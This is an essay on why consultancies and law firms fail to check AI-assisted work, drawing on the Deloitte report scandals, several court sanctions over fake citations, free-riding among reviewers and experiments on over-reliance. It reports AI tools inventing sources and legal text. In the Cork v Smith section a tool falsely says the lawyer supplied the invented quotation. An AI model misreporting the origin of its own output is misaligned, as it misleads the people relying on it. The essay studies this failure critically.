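A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had paid. Deloitte had also sent a corrected report on 26 September, after a review led by its chief risk officer, and insisted that none of the changes affected the findings or recommendations. The accompanying letter mentioned a new passage in the methodology about the agreed use of AI for code analysis, but no addition about the use of AI for citations.

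The findings may well have been sound. The job was mainly to examine software and business rules, and a false footnote about administrative law does not make a finding about the code wrong. But if the recommendations never depended on the academic works, citing those works was poor evidence of the care behind them. If they did depend on the works, replacing the works ought to have changed something. The department could not settle this by reading the report, because it had hired Deloitte as an outside expert to judge the system for it.

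Deloitte's accounts of its own checking also changed. In the September letter to finance officials, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output, corrected some errors and missed others. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), dated 14 October, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if somebody looked over the output without making the comparison with sources that the firm's training required, and a client cannot tell such a review from a proper one.

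Karp, writing in the Australian Financial Review, reported that the corrected report contained new citation errors and that two academics questioned whether their work was relevant to the passages that now cited it. They were concerned that Deloitte had replaced fake sources with real ones that had little bearing on welfare compliance. Checking that the sources exist would not reveal this problem, but checking whether they support the text would. The current version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), which dates from February 2026, made further corrections and replaced the first corrected report.

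The department could probably have caught the fake references itself. After the journalist's first query, its officials checked the footnotes one by one. The department's list for the final report has about 140 entries, and the officials marked roughly a third for review. Many of these had only small faults, such as an outdated link or a missing co-author, but the officials also searched for more than a dozen cited works without finding them. At the $15 per citation in the earlier example, checking the whole list would have cost about $2,100, or half a percent of the contract.

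So the client could tell whether the sources existed only by repeating a check that was part of what it had paid Deloitte for. Its own check was also inconsistent. Deloitte gave the wrong number for an ombudsman's report in five footnotes. The client's officials flagged three and marked the other two as accurate. Two other footnotes contained web addresses with a site's name repeated several times between plus signs and numbers, which looks like text copied from a chatbot's source links. The officials marked one as a broken link and the other as accurate.

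The refund was 22% of the fee and probably not the largest part of the penalty. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (Australian Financial Review, 2025) reported that the partner responsible was leaving the firm. The employment department's secretary believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. Finance officials had written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. They were also reviewing its place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

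### Newfoundland and Wellington

A second case came to light in Canada in November 2025. In May, Newfoundland and Labrador's health department had published a staffing plan by Deloitte that cost C$1.6 million. The news site The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan cited research papers that do not exist. Its reporters had reason to check the plan because a scandal over fabricated sources in the province's education plan had broken shortly before.

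Deloitte acknowledged that citations in the 526-page plan were wrong but stood by the plan, a health department spokesperson said in Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. Deloitte Canada told Fortune (2025) that it had not used AI to write the plan, only to support a small number of research citations. The province asked the firm to review the entire document, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*; so the firm whose checks had failed was left to do the checking. A public servant who submitted work based on such evidence would face a reprimand "at the very least", said Shepherd, a public policy scholar at Carleton University, in a report carried by Medicine Hat News (2025).

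In November 2025 the city council in Wellington, New Zealand's capital, released a NZ$435,000 Deloitte report on its staffing. Deloitte compared the number of staff per 1,000 households and concluded that the council had 330 too many, and that cutting them would save an average of NZ$33.9 million (RNZ, 2025). The public servants' union objected the same day, and the dispute is mainly about the analysis. According to PSA (2025), the fine print stated that the assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. Such a warning may protect the firm, but it leaves the client to do the checking.

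Errors emerged over the following months. Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, reports that Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used three-year-old data from a taxpayers' lobby group. According to a council paper from late August 2026, Deloitte had also counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever their hours, and treated jobs with "project" in the title as duplicates. Deloitte had overstated staffing expenses by NZ$21.5 million. The council gave 284 excess staff as a more accurate figure, 14% lower than Deloitte's, but warned that the new figure did not account for other assumptions that might be wrong.

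The mayor, Andrew Little, alleged in a radio interview that AI wrote "large chunks" of the report, but he did not identify them or give evidence. The week before, Deloitte had stood by the report, and a spokesperson said the firm uses AI tools where appropriate and requires a human to sign off any findings. People can double-count staff without AI, so the errors are not evidence that Deloitte used it.

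| Deloitte report | Who found the errors | Time to discovery | AI's role | Known consequences for Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian welfare compliance review | An academic, who went to a journalist | 7 weeks after the report's date | Admitted for citations and a case summary | A$97,587 repaid, a partner's departure, a review of its supplier status |
| Newfoundland and Labrador health staffing plan | A local news site | About 6 months after publication | Admitted for a few citations | A review of the whole plan and corrections |
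| Wellington council staffing report | Not reported for the first errors; a council paper set out more | About 9 months to the council paper | Alleged by the mayor | Public criticism by the mayor |

In the two cases with fake references, someone outside the contract found them. Australian finance officials told senators that they had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The client in Wellington, unlike the other two, could test Deloitte's numbers against its own records of how many people it employed, what they did and what it paid them.

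### Papers that no client paid for

Checks also failed in 2026 on marketing papers from KPMG, PwC and Accenture, which no client was paying for. If consultancies skip checks only because paying clients cannot see whether they were done, one would expect them to take more care with their own publicity, which carries the firm's name and which anyone can inspect.

The explanation could still apply if the paper's readers are treated as the clients. They cannot see whether anyone checked the paper either, and the firm has little reason to spend money on checking a paper that earns no fee. The firm also has nothing to refund. In the citation example, removing the $20,000 in refunds and costs from the $60,000 penalty would mean that checking the better AI's draft pays only when the probability of exposure is at least 24%, rather than 16%. A firm that considered such papers unimportant could have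 decided that the check was not worth the money.

But this version of the explanation fits any document with a low enough penalty for errors, whether or not clients can inspect it. Errors are also more likely to be caught in a published paper than in a confidential report. It seems at least as likely that nobody did the calculation. The person drafting a marketing paper may trust the tool or assume that an editor will check the sources, and bears only a small share of the damage to the firm's reputation. The papers are therefore evidence against relying on client inspection alone. Closer inspection by clients gives a firm a reason to check, but that does not help if the firm wrongly believes its work is already being checked.

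### The errors that outsiders can find

A fake reference is unusually easy to expose. Anyone can search a library catalogue for the book, and the supposed author has a personal reason to object. Crawford could say with certainty that she had not written two books attributed to her. Nobody is in a comparable position to expose a flawed cost forecast or a misjudged legal risk. Someone has to understand the subject, get the data and redo at least part of the work, and even then the firm can call it a difference of professional opinion. Deloitte did this when it described the conflict with the argument in Carney's article as "largely academic".

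Publication also affects which errors the public hears about. Governments often publish the reports they commission, while a company that pays for advice on a merger keeps it private. Suppose consultancies deliver 1,000 reports, of which 50 contain fake references and 200 contain serious analytical errors. Clients publish one report in five, and outsiders expose 40% of the published reports with fake references but only 3% of those with analytical errors. The public then hears of four reports with fake references and about one with analytical errors. Fake references therefore seem more than three times as common as analytical errors, although they are only a quarter as common.

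The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often consultants deliver unchecked work, and to how firms compare. All three government reports came from Deloitte, but it is a very large supplier of such reports, and the Australian scandal gave reporters and officials a reason to look at its other work. The Department of Finance asked Deloitte whether similar errors might "remain undetected elsewhere". When people find errors in one report, they search others, so known cases tend to cluster even if the errors are spread evenly.

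An exposed error does more damage to a firm if it prompts clients to go back through a hundred old reports, because the firm risks a penalty for every fault they find. A firm with many unchecked reports in its clients' files therefore has more to lose from the first discovery than a firm with one. But this extra deterrent is also strongest for errors that clients can find quickly, such as those in footnotes, where officials rechecking old reports are likely to start.

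A consultancy that responds rationally to these incidents will check its references first, because they are easy to check and false ones get firms into the newspapers. That would improve the reports somewhat, but it would also remove one of the few signs an outsider has that a report went unchecked. In the Australian report, the invented books showed that nobody had compared the citations with their sources, which gave the department a reason to question the rest. If software had removed only the false citations, the report would have looked better, but its analysis would have been no more reliable.

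### The cost of admitting to AI use

When a client asks whether a firm used AI, the firm has a reason not to answer honestly, because admitting it lowers trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge those who disclose using AI at work, including supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it than in those who said nothing. The effect persisted when the disclosure was worded differently and when it was mandatory. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

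Exposure by a third party did more damage than voluntary disclosure. But disclosure always brings some loss, and a silent firm loses only if somebody finds out, so disclosing is the better choice only when discovery is likely enough. If exposure does three times as much damage as disclosure, a firm does better by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. Fake references raise that chance because they make people suspect AI. An accurate draft shows almost no sign of AI use, so the firms with the cleanest AI output have the least reason to disclose it.

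*Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports the same reluctance among employees. Across four experiments with 4,439 participants, people expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI, and observers did judge AI users more harshly. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. That could help consultancies, whose clients may expect them to use the best available tools. Both sets of experiments measured people's opinions, which may not predict how a client chooses between two firms. The penalty may also fade as more clients use AI themselves.

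The Australian case fits this pattern, although it does not prove the motive. Deloitte asked permission to use AI for code analysis, where it could present the tool as a benefit to the client and the software ran on the department's own systems. It did not mention using AI to complete citations, although its internal policy required it to tell the client. The team may have feared the reaction, or they may have thought formatting footnotes was too trivial to report, like using a spell-checker.

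Clients can treat a firm's silence as a sign that it used AI only if they can test what firms tell them. If they could, firms that did not use AI would quickly say so, and clients could assume the worst of the rest. But when drafts leave no trace, a firm can deny using AI with little risk. Assuming the worst of silent firms would also penalise AI use rather than carelessness, since a firm may use AI for every draft and still check every line, and a report written by hand can be bad.

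Clients learn little about the checks from being told that AI was used. Deloitte said in Wellington that it uses AI where appropriate and that a human signs off the findings. This would be true whether the human had spent a week comparing the numbers with the council's payroll or ten minutes reading the summary.

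## How checking fails between people inside a firm

The calculations so far have treated a firm as a single decision-maker that either checks a draft or doesn't. But several people handle each document, and each decides how carefully to read it. In a law firm, a draft may go through a junior associate, a senior associate and a partner before it leaves the firm. With that many readers, few errors should get through.

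Suppose two careful readers each catch 80% of the errors in a draft. If they miss errors independently, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If each instead reads lightly because the other is reading too, and catches only 10%, together they miss 90% of 90%, or 81%. That is about four times the 20% that one careful reader would miss alone. Economists call this reliance on other people's effort free-riding.

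| Readers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One careful | 20% |
| Two careful | 4% |
| One careful, one skimming | 18% |
| Two skimming | 81% |
| Five skimming | 59% |

The 4% figure is optimistic, because readers tend to miss the same things. If both readers focus on the argument and neither opens the cited cases, the second reader adds no protection against a fake citation.

### The economics of teams

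In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered two men lifting cargo onto a truck. Anyone can see how much they load together, but not how hard each man lifts, so either can ease off and share the loss with the other. They proposed a monitor who watches the team and keeps whatever is left after paying its members, which gives the monitor a reason not to slack too. The partners of a law firm roughly fit this role, since they supervise the work and share the profits.

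Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if the members of a team divide everything it earns, and pay depends only on the joint result, no way of dividing the earnings gives all of them a reason to work as hard as would be best for the team. This is because each member bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it produces. One remedy is to make every member pay a penalty to somebody outside the team if the team fails.

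The same logic applies to reading drafts. Suppose a draft contains one serious error, which costs the firm $10,000 on average if it gets through. Skimming is free and catches the error 10% of the time, while careful reading takes $1,000 worth of effort and catches it 80% of the time. Two readers split any loss equally. If one reader knows the other is only skimming, reading carefully saves the first reader about $3,150, so it is worth the effort. But if one reader is already reading carefully, the other would save only $700 by doing the same, and so skims. A second careful reading would still benefit the firm, because it would save $1,400 in total for $1,000 worth of effort.

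A single careful reading would save the firm about $4,600. But if five people share the loss, it saves each of them only about $920, even when they all know the others are skimming, so nobody reads carefully.

If two readers understand each other's habits, one of them should therefore read carefully, and together they should miss 18% of errors. They miss 81% only if each wrongly believes that the other is reading carefully. Such beliefs can last a long time, because when a colleague returns a draft without changes, the other reader can't tell how carefully they read it.

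### Cork v Smith and the rule that did not exist

In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, the English insolvency judge Mullen (2026) reconstructed one such failure almost minute by minute from the lawyers' messages and 59 pages of chats with an AI tool. Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, had applied to the High Court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to other practitioners because he was changing firms. Judges usually approve these applications without a hearing, and nobody opposes them. In this case, Pinsent Masons also asked the court to release the departing practitioner from liability. On 20 March 2026 the court asked what power it had to grant that release in a liquidation.

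A recently qualified solicitor, whom Mullen calls Lawyer A, put the question to an AI tool the firm was piloting. The tool first suggested a rule that is actually about inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, the basis of the application, and the tool answered that its fifth paragraph expressly provided for release. The real paragraph only governs who may apply in certain cases. Asked for the exact words, the tool produced a provision in convincing legal style, with two lettered sub-clauses. It also said that it was not fully confident of the wording and that Lawyer A should check it against the government's legislation website.

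That day, Lawyer A emailed the invented text to the senior associate on the case, without mentioning the AI tool or its warning. The senior associate had once looked for such a power herself without success. She assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed, and she did not look up the rule. Her assumption was plausible because courts had granted release in other cases.

On 30 March Lawyer A had the tool draft a letter to the court and sent it to the senior associate and the partner shortly after noon. The partner relied on Lawyer A and took the quotation at face value, replying at 1.10pm that the documents looked "good to go". An hour later, after what she later described as a cursory review, the senior associate also approved the letter because the partner had already checked it, though his check had not covered the quotation.

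At 2.27pm, after receiving both approvals, Lawyer A asked the tool again for the rule's exact words. The tool repeated the invented text and strongly recommended verifying it, then tried to look up the rule and failed. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation had come from, the tool wrongly answered that Lawyer A had supplied it. Lawyer A then described the text as more of a paraphrase, and the tool recommended either checking the real wording, which would take a few minutes, or removing the quotation marks. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks, left the text in italics after the words "which provides as follows", and sent the letter at 2.51pm.

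At least five of the tool's answers had included advice to check the rule, but only Lawyer A saw any of those answers. The two people with enough experience to take the warnings seriously received a draft without them.

Saving money explains little of this failure to check. The check would have been free and taken minutes, and the error was almost certain to be found because the court had asked about exactly this point. A lawyer weighing the effort of checking against the risk would have looked up the rule.

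### The second letter

Mullen looked up the rule himself, searched for the phrases attributed to it and found nothing. On 14 April the court asked Pinsent Masons where the words came from. Lawyer A asked the tool again, and it attributed them to a different paragraph. Lawyer A then pasted in the whole of rule 12.37, and this time the tool correctly answered that the wording appeared nowhere in it and that the firm should say so frankly and withdraw the claim.

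The senior associate asked Lawyer A where the text had come from and said that if it was a summary, they had to explain that. Lawyer A said it was. The senior associate suggested telling the court that the text was "a summary conclusion drawn from X Y and Z", expecting Lawyer A to fill in the real sources. Lawyer A instead pasted her message into the AI tool, which replaced X, Y and Z with provisions it selected.

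She did check this letter, comparing the provisions in it with the legislation. But the letter's main claim was about how Lawyer A had arrived at the wording, which the legislation could not confirm. To check that, she needed to ask Lawyer A to show her the research. The tool had attached a note to its draft advising the lawyers to make sure that this explanation matched what had happened. The reference to rule 12.37(5) puzzled her, but she approved the letter anyway, and the partner never saw it.

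Pinsent Masons' written AI policy warned that AI could fabricate material, made users accountable for their work and required a qualified person to check AI-assisted client work "in the usual way". These supervisors' usual way of checking included trusting that a solicitor who quoted a statute had read it. Mullen accepted that they might have expected this, but found that they had apparently failed to supervise Lawyer A adequately, because either could have exposed the error by checking the statute's text. He also said that someone should have made clear to Lawyer A that they must check every reference and tell supervisors when they had used AI.

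These findings were provisional, because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses and Lawyer A had not given a statement. Mullen publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors and left the rest to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself. The clients got their transfer order on 8 May, through new solicitors, and Pinsent Masons agreed to pay their extra costs. Mullen wrote that he might have taken no further action if the firm had given the true explanation in April and apologised, so the second failure to check probably did the firm more harm than the first.

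### Lacey v. State Farm and the outline from another firm

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, the unchecked work passed between two law firms. Ellis George and K&L Gates both represented the policyholder, Jackie Lacey, who wanted internal documents that State Farm was withholding as legally privileged. In April 2025 a partner at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for trial, used three AI tools, two of them made for lawyers, to research an outline for a brief on this point. He emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and nobody there asked how he had produced it.

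The K&L Gates associate who wrote the brief found further cases on Westlaw and verified those. The associate, who had once worked at Ellis George, did not verify the cases in the outline, believing that firm's lawyers would already have checked them. A K&L Gates partner commented on the argument and presumed the citations would be checked before filing. Ellis George then took over the final version, and the partner who had made the outline assumed they had already been checked.

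K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had completed training, and the lawyers on this brief had no access to any. But the policy only restricted which tools the firm's staff could use, so it did not stop AI output from reaching these lawyers in an email from a trusted colleague.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were false. The brief went to a special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute over documents. He found its authorities persuasive enough to look them up, could not verify two of them, and emailed the lawyers that afternoon. Within about two hours they filed a new version that corrected those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The covering email said the original references had been included inadvertently and did not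 mention AI. The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had expected only those two citations to be affected and had attributed the problem to technical difficulties with the filing.

This gave the lawyers a second chance to check and a strong reason to use it, because a nonexistent case casts doubt on the rest of the document, as the invented books did in Deloitte's Australian report. The lawyers treated the error as an isolated slip. The full set of errors came out only after the special master demanded sworn explanations and a review of every citation.

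He ordered the two firms to pay $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the other side's costs, a total of $31,100. He also threw out the brief and refused Lacey's request for help with the documents. The firms had objected that this would punish their client. He agreed that she was clearly not at fault, but thought that losing a motion would deter other lawyers. Lacey therefore bore part of the loss, although she paid none of the money. He did not penalize any individual lawyer because he considered the affair a "collective debacle".

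### Johnson v. Dunn and the supervisor's citations

Firms usually rely on senior people to correct junior people's mistakes. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the mistakes came from a supervisor. Butler Snow, a large law firm, was defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes how the firm's lawyers filed two motions with five false citations.

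William Cranford drafted the motions in May 2025 and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of law and inserted the results without looking them up. Cranford corrected grammar and typing errors in these additions, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not normally check citations from his supervisors.

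Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. He explained that he read it in less detail than he would have as the only reviewer because Reeves had already reviewed it. Of all these cases, his explanation comes closest to a first-hand description of free-riding.

Each motion carried four lawyers' names. One of the lawyers named on the first was an associate who had received the drafts by email but had not reviewed them. On the second, Cranford had mistakenly included a lawyer who had never seen the motion, although she had written publicly about the dangers of misusing AI in legal work. To the opposing side, each motion appeared to have four lawyers behind it, but none of the four had opened the five cases that Reeves added. Checking them would have cost $75 at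 the $15 per citation in the earlier example.

Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about fabricated material in June 2023. Its policy required them to get written permission from a practice group leader before using tools like ChatGPT for research, and to check the results fully. Lunsford, who would have given Reeves that permission, told the court that he had never received such a request. The lack of requests could mean that his lawyers weren't using these tools for research or that somebody was using them without permission.

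After the errors came out, the firm paid 28 lawyers from another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in the group's filings since April 2023. They found no other fabricated ones. That counts in the group's favour and helps explain why its members had stopped checking each other's work. Trusting whoever added a citation had apparently caused no trouble for two years, so nobody had a reason to find out whether anyone was verifying the citations.

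The court reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed all three from the case and referred them to the authorities that license lawyers. Each received the whole penalty instead of a third of it, much as in Holmström's solution. The court released the firm because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the misconduct.

The client had to change lawyers in the case, but did not pay for the faulty motions or the investigation. It also seemed ready to keep using the firm. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) puts Butler Snow's income from this client since 2020 at more than $40 million. At the hearing, a representative of Alabama's attorney general called Lunsford the office's "counsel of choice". In the earlier citation example, losing a client's future business made up two thirds of the penalty for an exposed error, but there was little sign of that loss here.

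### Sullivan & Cromwell's two safeguards

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologised to the judge for AI hallucinations in the motion. The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, where they were taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its lawyers' manual also required independent checks of every citation. The firm did not tell the court who had ignored these rules.

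Unlike the other firms, Sullivan & Cromwell said that the motion had also been through a separate citation review, which applied to all legal work, with or without AI. The reviewer should have caught what the AI user missed, but found neither the AI errors nor other errors that seemed to come at least partly from people. The review was probably unreliable for ordinary human mistakes too, and the firm might not have noticed this if another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had not pointed out the errors.

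According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026), the firm made roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents. Some concerned only citation style, but others fixed wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. A reviewer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed many of the substantive errors.

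Joe Patrice, who wrote the article, suspects that people edit more lightly when they join late and receive something that already looks finished. He recommends that a junior lawyer check every citation against a printed copy of the case and that a more senior lawyer then repeat the whole check. Two careful readers would miss very little, but the second is strongly tempted to assume that the first has done the job, and Patrice's proposal does nothing to remove that temptation.

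### Who knew, who could have checked and who paid

| Case | Who knew of the AI use before filing | Who could have checked cheaply | Who bore the loss | Written AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cork v Smith* | The junior solicitor | Any of the three lawyers, by reading one rule online | The firm, which covered the clients' extra costs; the clients, through delay | Yes |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | The partner who made the outline | Lawyers at either firm | The firms, which paid $31,100; the client, who lost the relief she wanted | Yes at K&L Gates; the court papers describe none at Ellis George |
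| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Reeves | Reeves, Cranford or Lunsford | The three lawyers; the firm, which paid for the investigation; the client, who had to change lawyers | Yes |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | The firm did not say | The person who used the AI, or the citation reviewers | The firm's reputation; the liquidators, who lost a couple of weeks in Above the Law's estimate | Yes, with compulsory training |

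People outside the firms found the errors in all four cases within about two weeks. Deloitte's clients waited between seven weeks and nine months for errors to be found. Judges and opposing lawyers look up citations as part of their work, so a court filing has at least one reader who does not depend on the firm's own checks. A consultancy report may have no such reader, so the same failures could remain hidden for years.

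### When quoting no longer requires reading

Relying on colleagues is often sensible, because one careful check per citation is usually enough and having every partner recheck every citation would be slow and expensive. Lunsford said his group understood that whoever added an authority would make sure it was accurate. This arrangement used to work partly because lawyers generally had to open cases to find useful ones, and had the judgment in front of them when they copied a sentence from it.

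With AI, a lawyer can add a precise quotation without having seen the source. The page looks the same as if the lawyer had read it, so the next reader still assumes that somebody has. The supervisors in *Cork v Smith* made this mistake about a statute, and the K&L Gates associate made it about an outline full of cases.

AI policies do little to correct it because they mostly instruct the person using the tool. In the first three cases, the other lawyers who approved the documents did not know that anyone had used AI. A rule to verify AI output does not help a reviewer who believes that a colleague did the research by hand. Firms could require people to label AI-assisted drafts, and the Ellis George partner accepted that he should have told his colleagues. But Reif, Larrick and Soll found that employees expect others to think them lazier if they admit to using AI, and a junior lawyer has more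 reason than most to worry about that.

A firm can avoid depending on such admissions by checking every citation, wherever it came from. Butler Snow promised to do this after its motions failed, and also to make clear that junior lawyers must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior lawyer wrote it. A universal check can also fail, as it did at Sullivan & Cromwell. Whether it works depends largely on whether one identifiable person has to do it.

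In the earlier example, reading carefully costs a single named checker $1,000 and saves them $7,000, because they would bear the whole $10,000 loss. When five people shared the loss, the same effort was not worthwhile for any of them. But naming a checker gives everyone else an excuse to skim. One careful reader and one skimmer would together miss about 18% of errors, compared with 4% if both read carefully and 81% if both skimmed.

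The checker's colleagues also need a way to see that the check took place. In *Cork v Smith*, the AI tool had suggested attaching the relevant extract of the rule to the letter for the judge to consult. If Pinsent Masons had required this whenever its lawyers quoted legislation, Lawyer A would have had to open the real rule to finish the letter. Even in a cursory review, both supervisors could then have noticed if the extract was missing or did not match the quotation.

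## Is it incentive or misplaced trust? Surveys and experiments

The burden of checking explains little of Lawyer A's failure to check in *Cork v Smith*, but it may matter more in other cases. Higher stakes should make people check more if they skip checks because checking isn't worth it to them, but may make little difference if they trust the tool too much or are too tired or rushed to check.

The two explanations overlap, because the value people see in a check depends on how often they think the AI is wrong. Suppose that checking a quotation takes $15 of a lawyer's time and that the court will notice any error. A lawyer who thinks one quotation in ten is wrong will check if an error costs more than $150, while a lawyer who thinks one in 1,000 is wrong will check only if it costs more than $15,000. A large penalty can therefore fail to make a rational lawyer check if the lawyer underestimates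 how often the AI is wrong.

### What people report and what they click

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025) gives the figures for Australian workers as 57% and 59%. It also reports that 51% had presented AI-generated content as their own, so colleagues had no reason to check that content more closely than usual.

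These percentages count people, so someone who once forwarded a trivial email unchecked counts the same as someone who does it with every client memo. Workers may also forget or play down what they did. KPMG, which co-produced the study, sells advice on managing AI and benefits if employers find the results alarming. The survey is decent evidence that unchecked use is common, but it cannot show why, since a worker who trusts the tool and one who thinks checking is a waste of time would give the same answer.

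Recorded behaviour is consistent with this. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tracked whether people looked at the sources that AI chatbots cited. ChatGPT's users looked most often, but they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Most were still satisfied with the answers. In another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. This partly supports the incentive explanation, though on average the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

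### Does paying for accuracy help?

In 2026 Shaw and Nave reported three experiments with 1,372 people in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants solved short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and they could consult an AI assistant. Shaw and Nave had secretly set the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. When these participants consulted the assistant, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

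Stakes do seem to matter, but participants still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also introduced payment and feedback together. The feedback exposed the assistant's mistakes, so some of the improvement may have come from lower trust rather than the money.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without feedback. They asked six questions that their AI tool nearly always got wrong, about small details in films such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In an experiment with 843 people, some earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before each question. Among those with access to the AI, these incentives cut requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, raised accuracy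 from 11% to 16%, and raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%. Among people with the same incentives but no AI, that share was 41%.

Under these rules, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with the AI were right about 16% of the time, so they lost roughly six cents per question when they could have lost nothing by saying they didn't know. Incentives alone don't easily explain this result, because people who knew how bad the advice was would have stopped answering. In a similar experiment, participants with the AI reported about twice as much confidence as those without it. But Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would fail, and trusting a chatbot about films may be sensible in general.

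Money had smaller effects in other studies. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), in which people answered questions with and without a chatbot, accuracy was 3 percentage points higher in the pilot that paid for correct answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus did not significantly raise human raters' overall accuracy or reduce their over-reliance on AI assistance, though it appeared to help on harder examples. In Shaw and Nave's study, pay and feedback together raised accuracy by 14 points on puzzles where participants could consult the assistant. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people may need to learn that the AI makes mistakes before money has much effect.

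Ten cents may be too little to change people's habits. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) tested larger bonuses. Its 52 participants diagnosed an invented disease in simulated X-rays of virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40 images. One group stood to lose a £4.50 bonus, almost as much as the £5 everyone received for taking part, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The other group had a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild.

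The group with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. The sample is small, and participants could check the AI's answers only against the image and what they had learned in a tutorial. Extra effort may only have made them doubt their own judgement. A lawyer who doubts a quotation can check it against the statute, so higher stakes should do more to improve checks of whether a source supports a claim than judgements like these.

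### Paying for the effort itself

An employer can also reward people for working independently of the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept the AI's answer or try it themselves.

| Payment for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Tried, but gave the AI's answer | Overall accuracy |
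|---|---|---|---|
| 6p, however they reached it | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for trying it themselves | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for trying it themselves when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

The bonuses changed behaviour greatly, which is good evidence that people rely on AI partly because they are not rewarded for effort. Accuracy hardly changed, though. Some participants admitted choosing to "solve" photographs on which they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. The third column probably overstates this gaming, since someone who honestly works out the right answer will also match the AI when it is correct. The targeted bonus did help on photographs where people were better than the AI, raising accuracy from about 50% to 57%.

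A bonus is harder to game if it pays for a specific action that leaves a record. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), a study of misleading images on social media, paid some participants $1 for each post on which they started a reverse image search, whether or not they judged the post correctly. Others earned $1 for each correct judgement. In the study, incentives improved both checking and judgement. Participants could still start a search and ignore the results, but the researchers knew that the search had taken place.

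### Knowing which answers to check

Few people can check everything, so ideally they would check most when the AI is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that, without an uncertainty display, people did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. When the AI showed its uncertainty about the answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Showing uncertainty about individual relations within the answer also directed checks towards errors, but showing it for each token (roughly, each word) made no significant difference.

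This supports the trust explanation, because better information changed which answers people checked while their pay stayed the same. But even the best-informed group did not run a search for about half of the wrong answers. Some of them may have decided that searching was not worth the effort.

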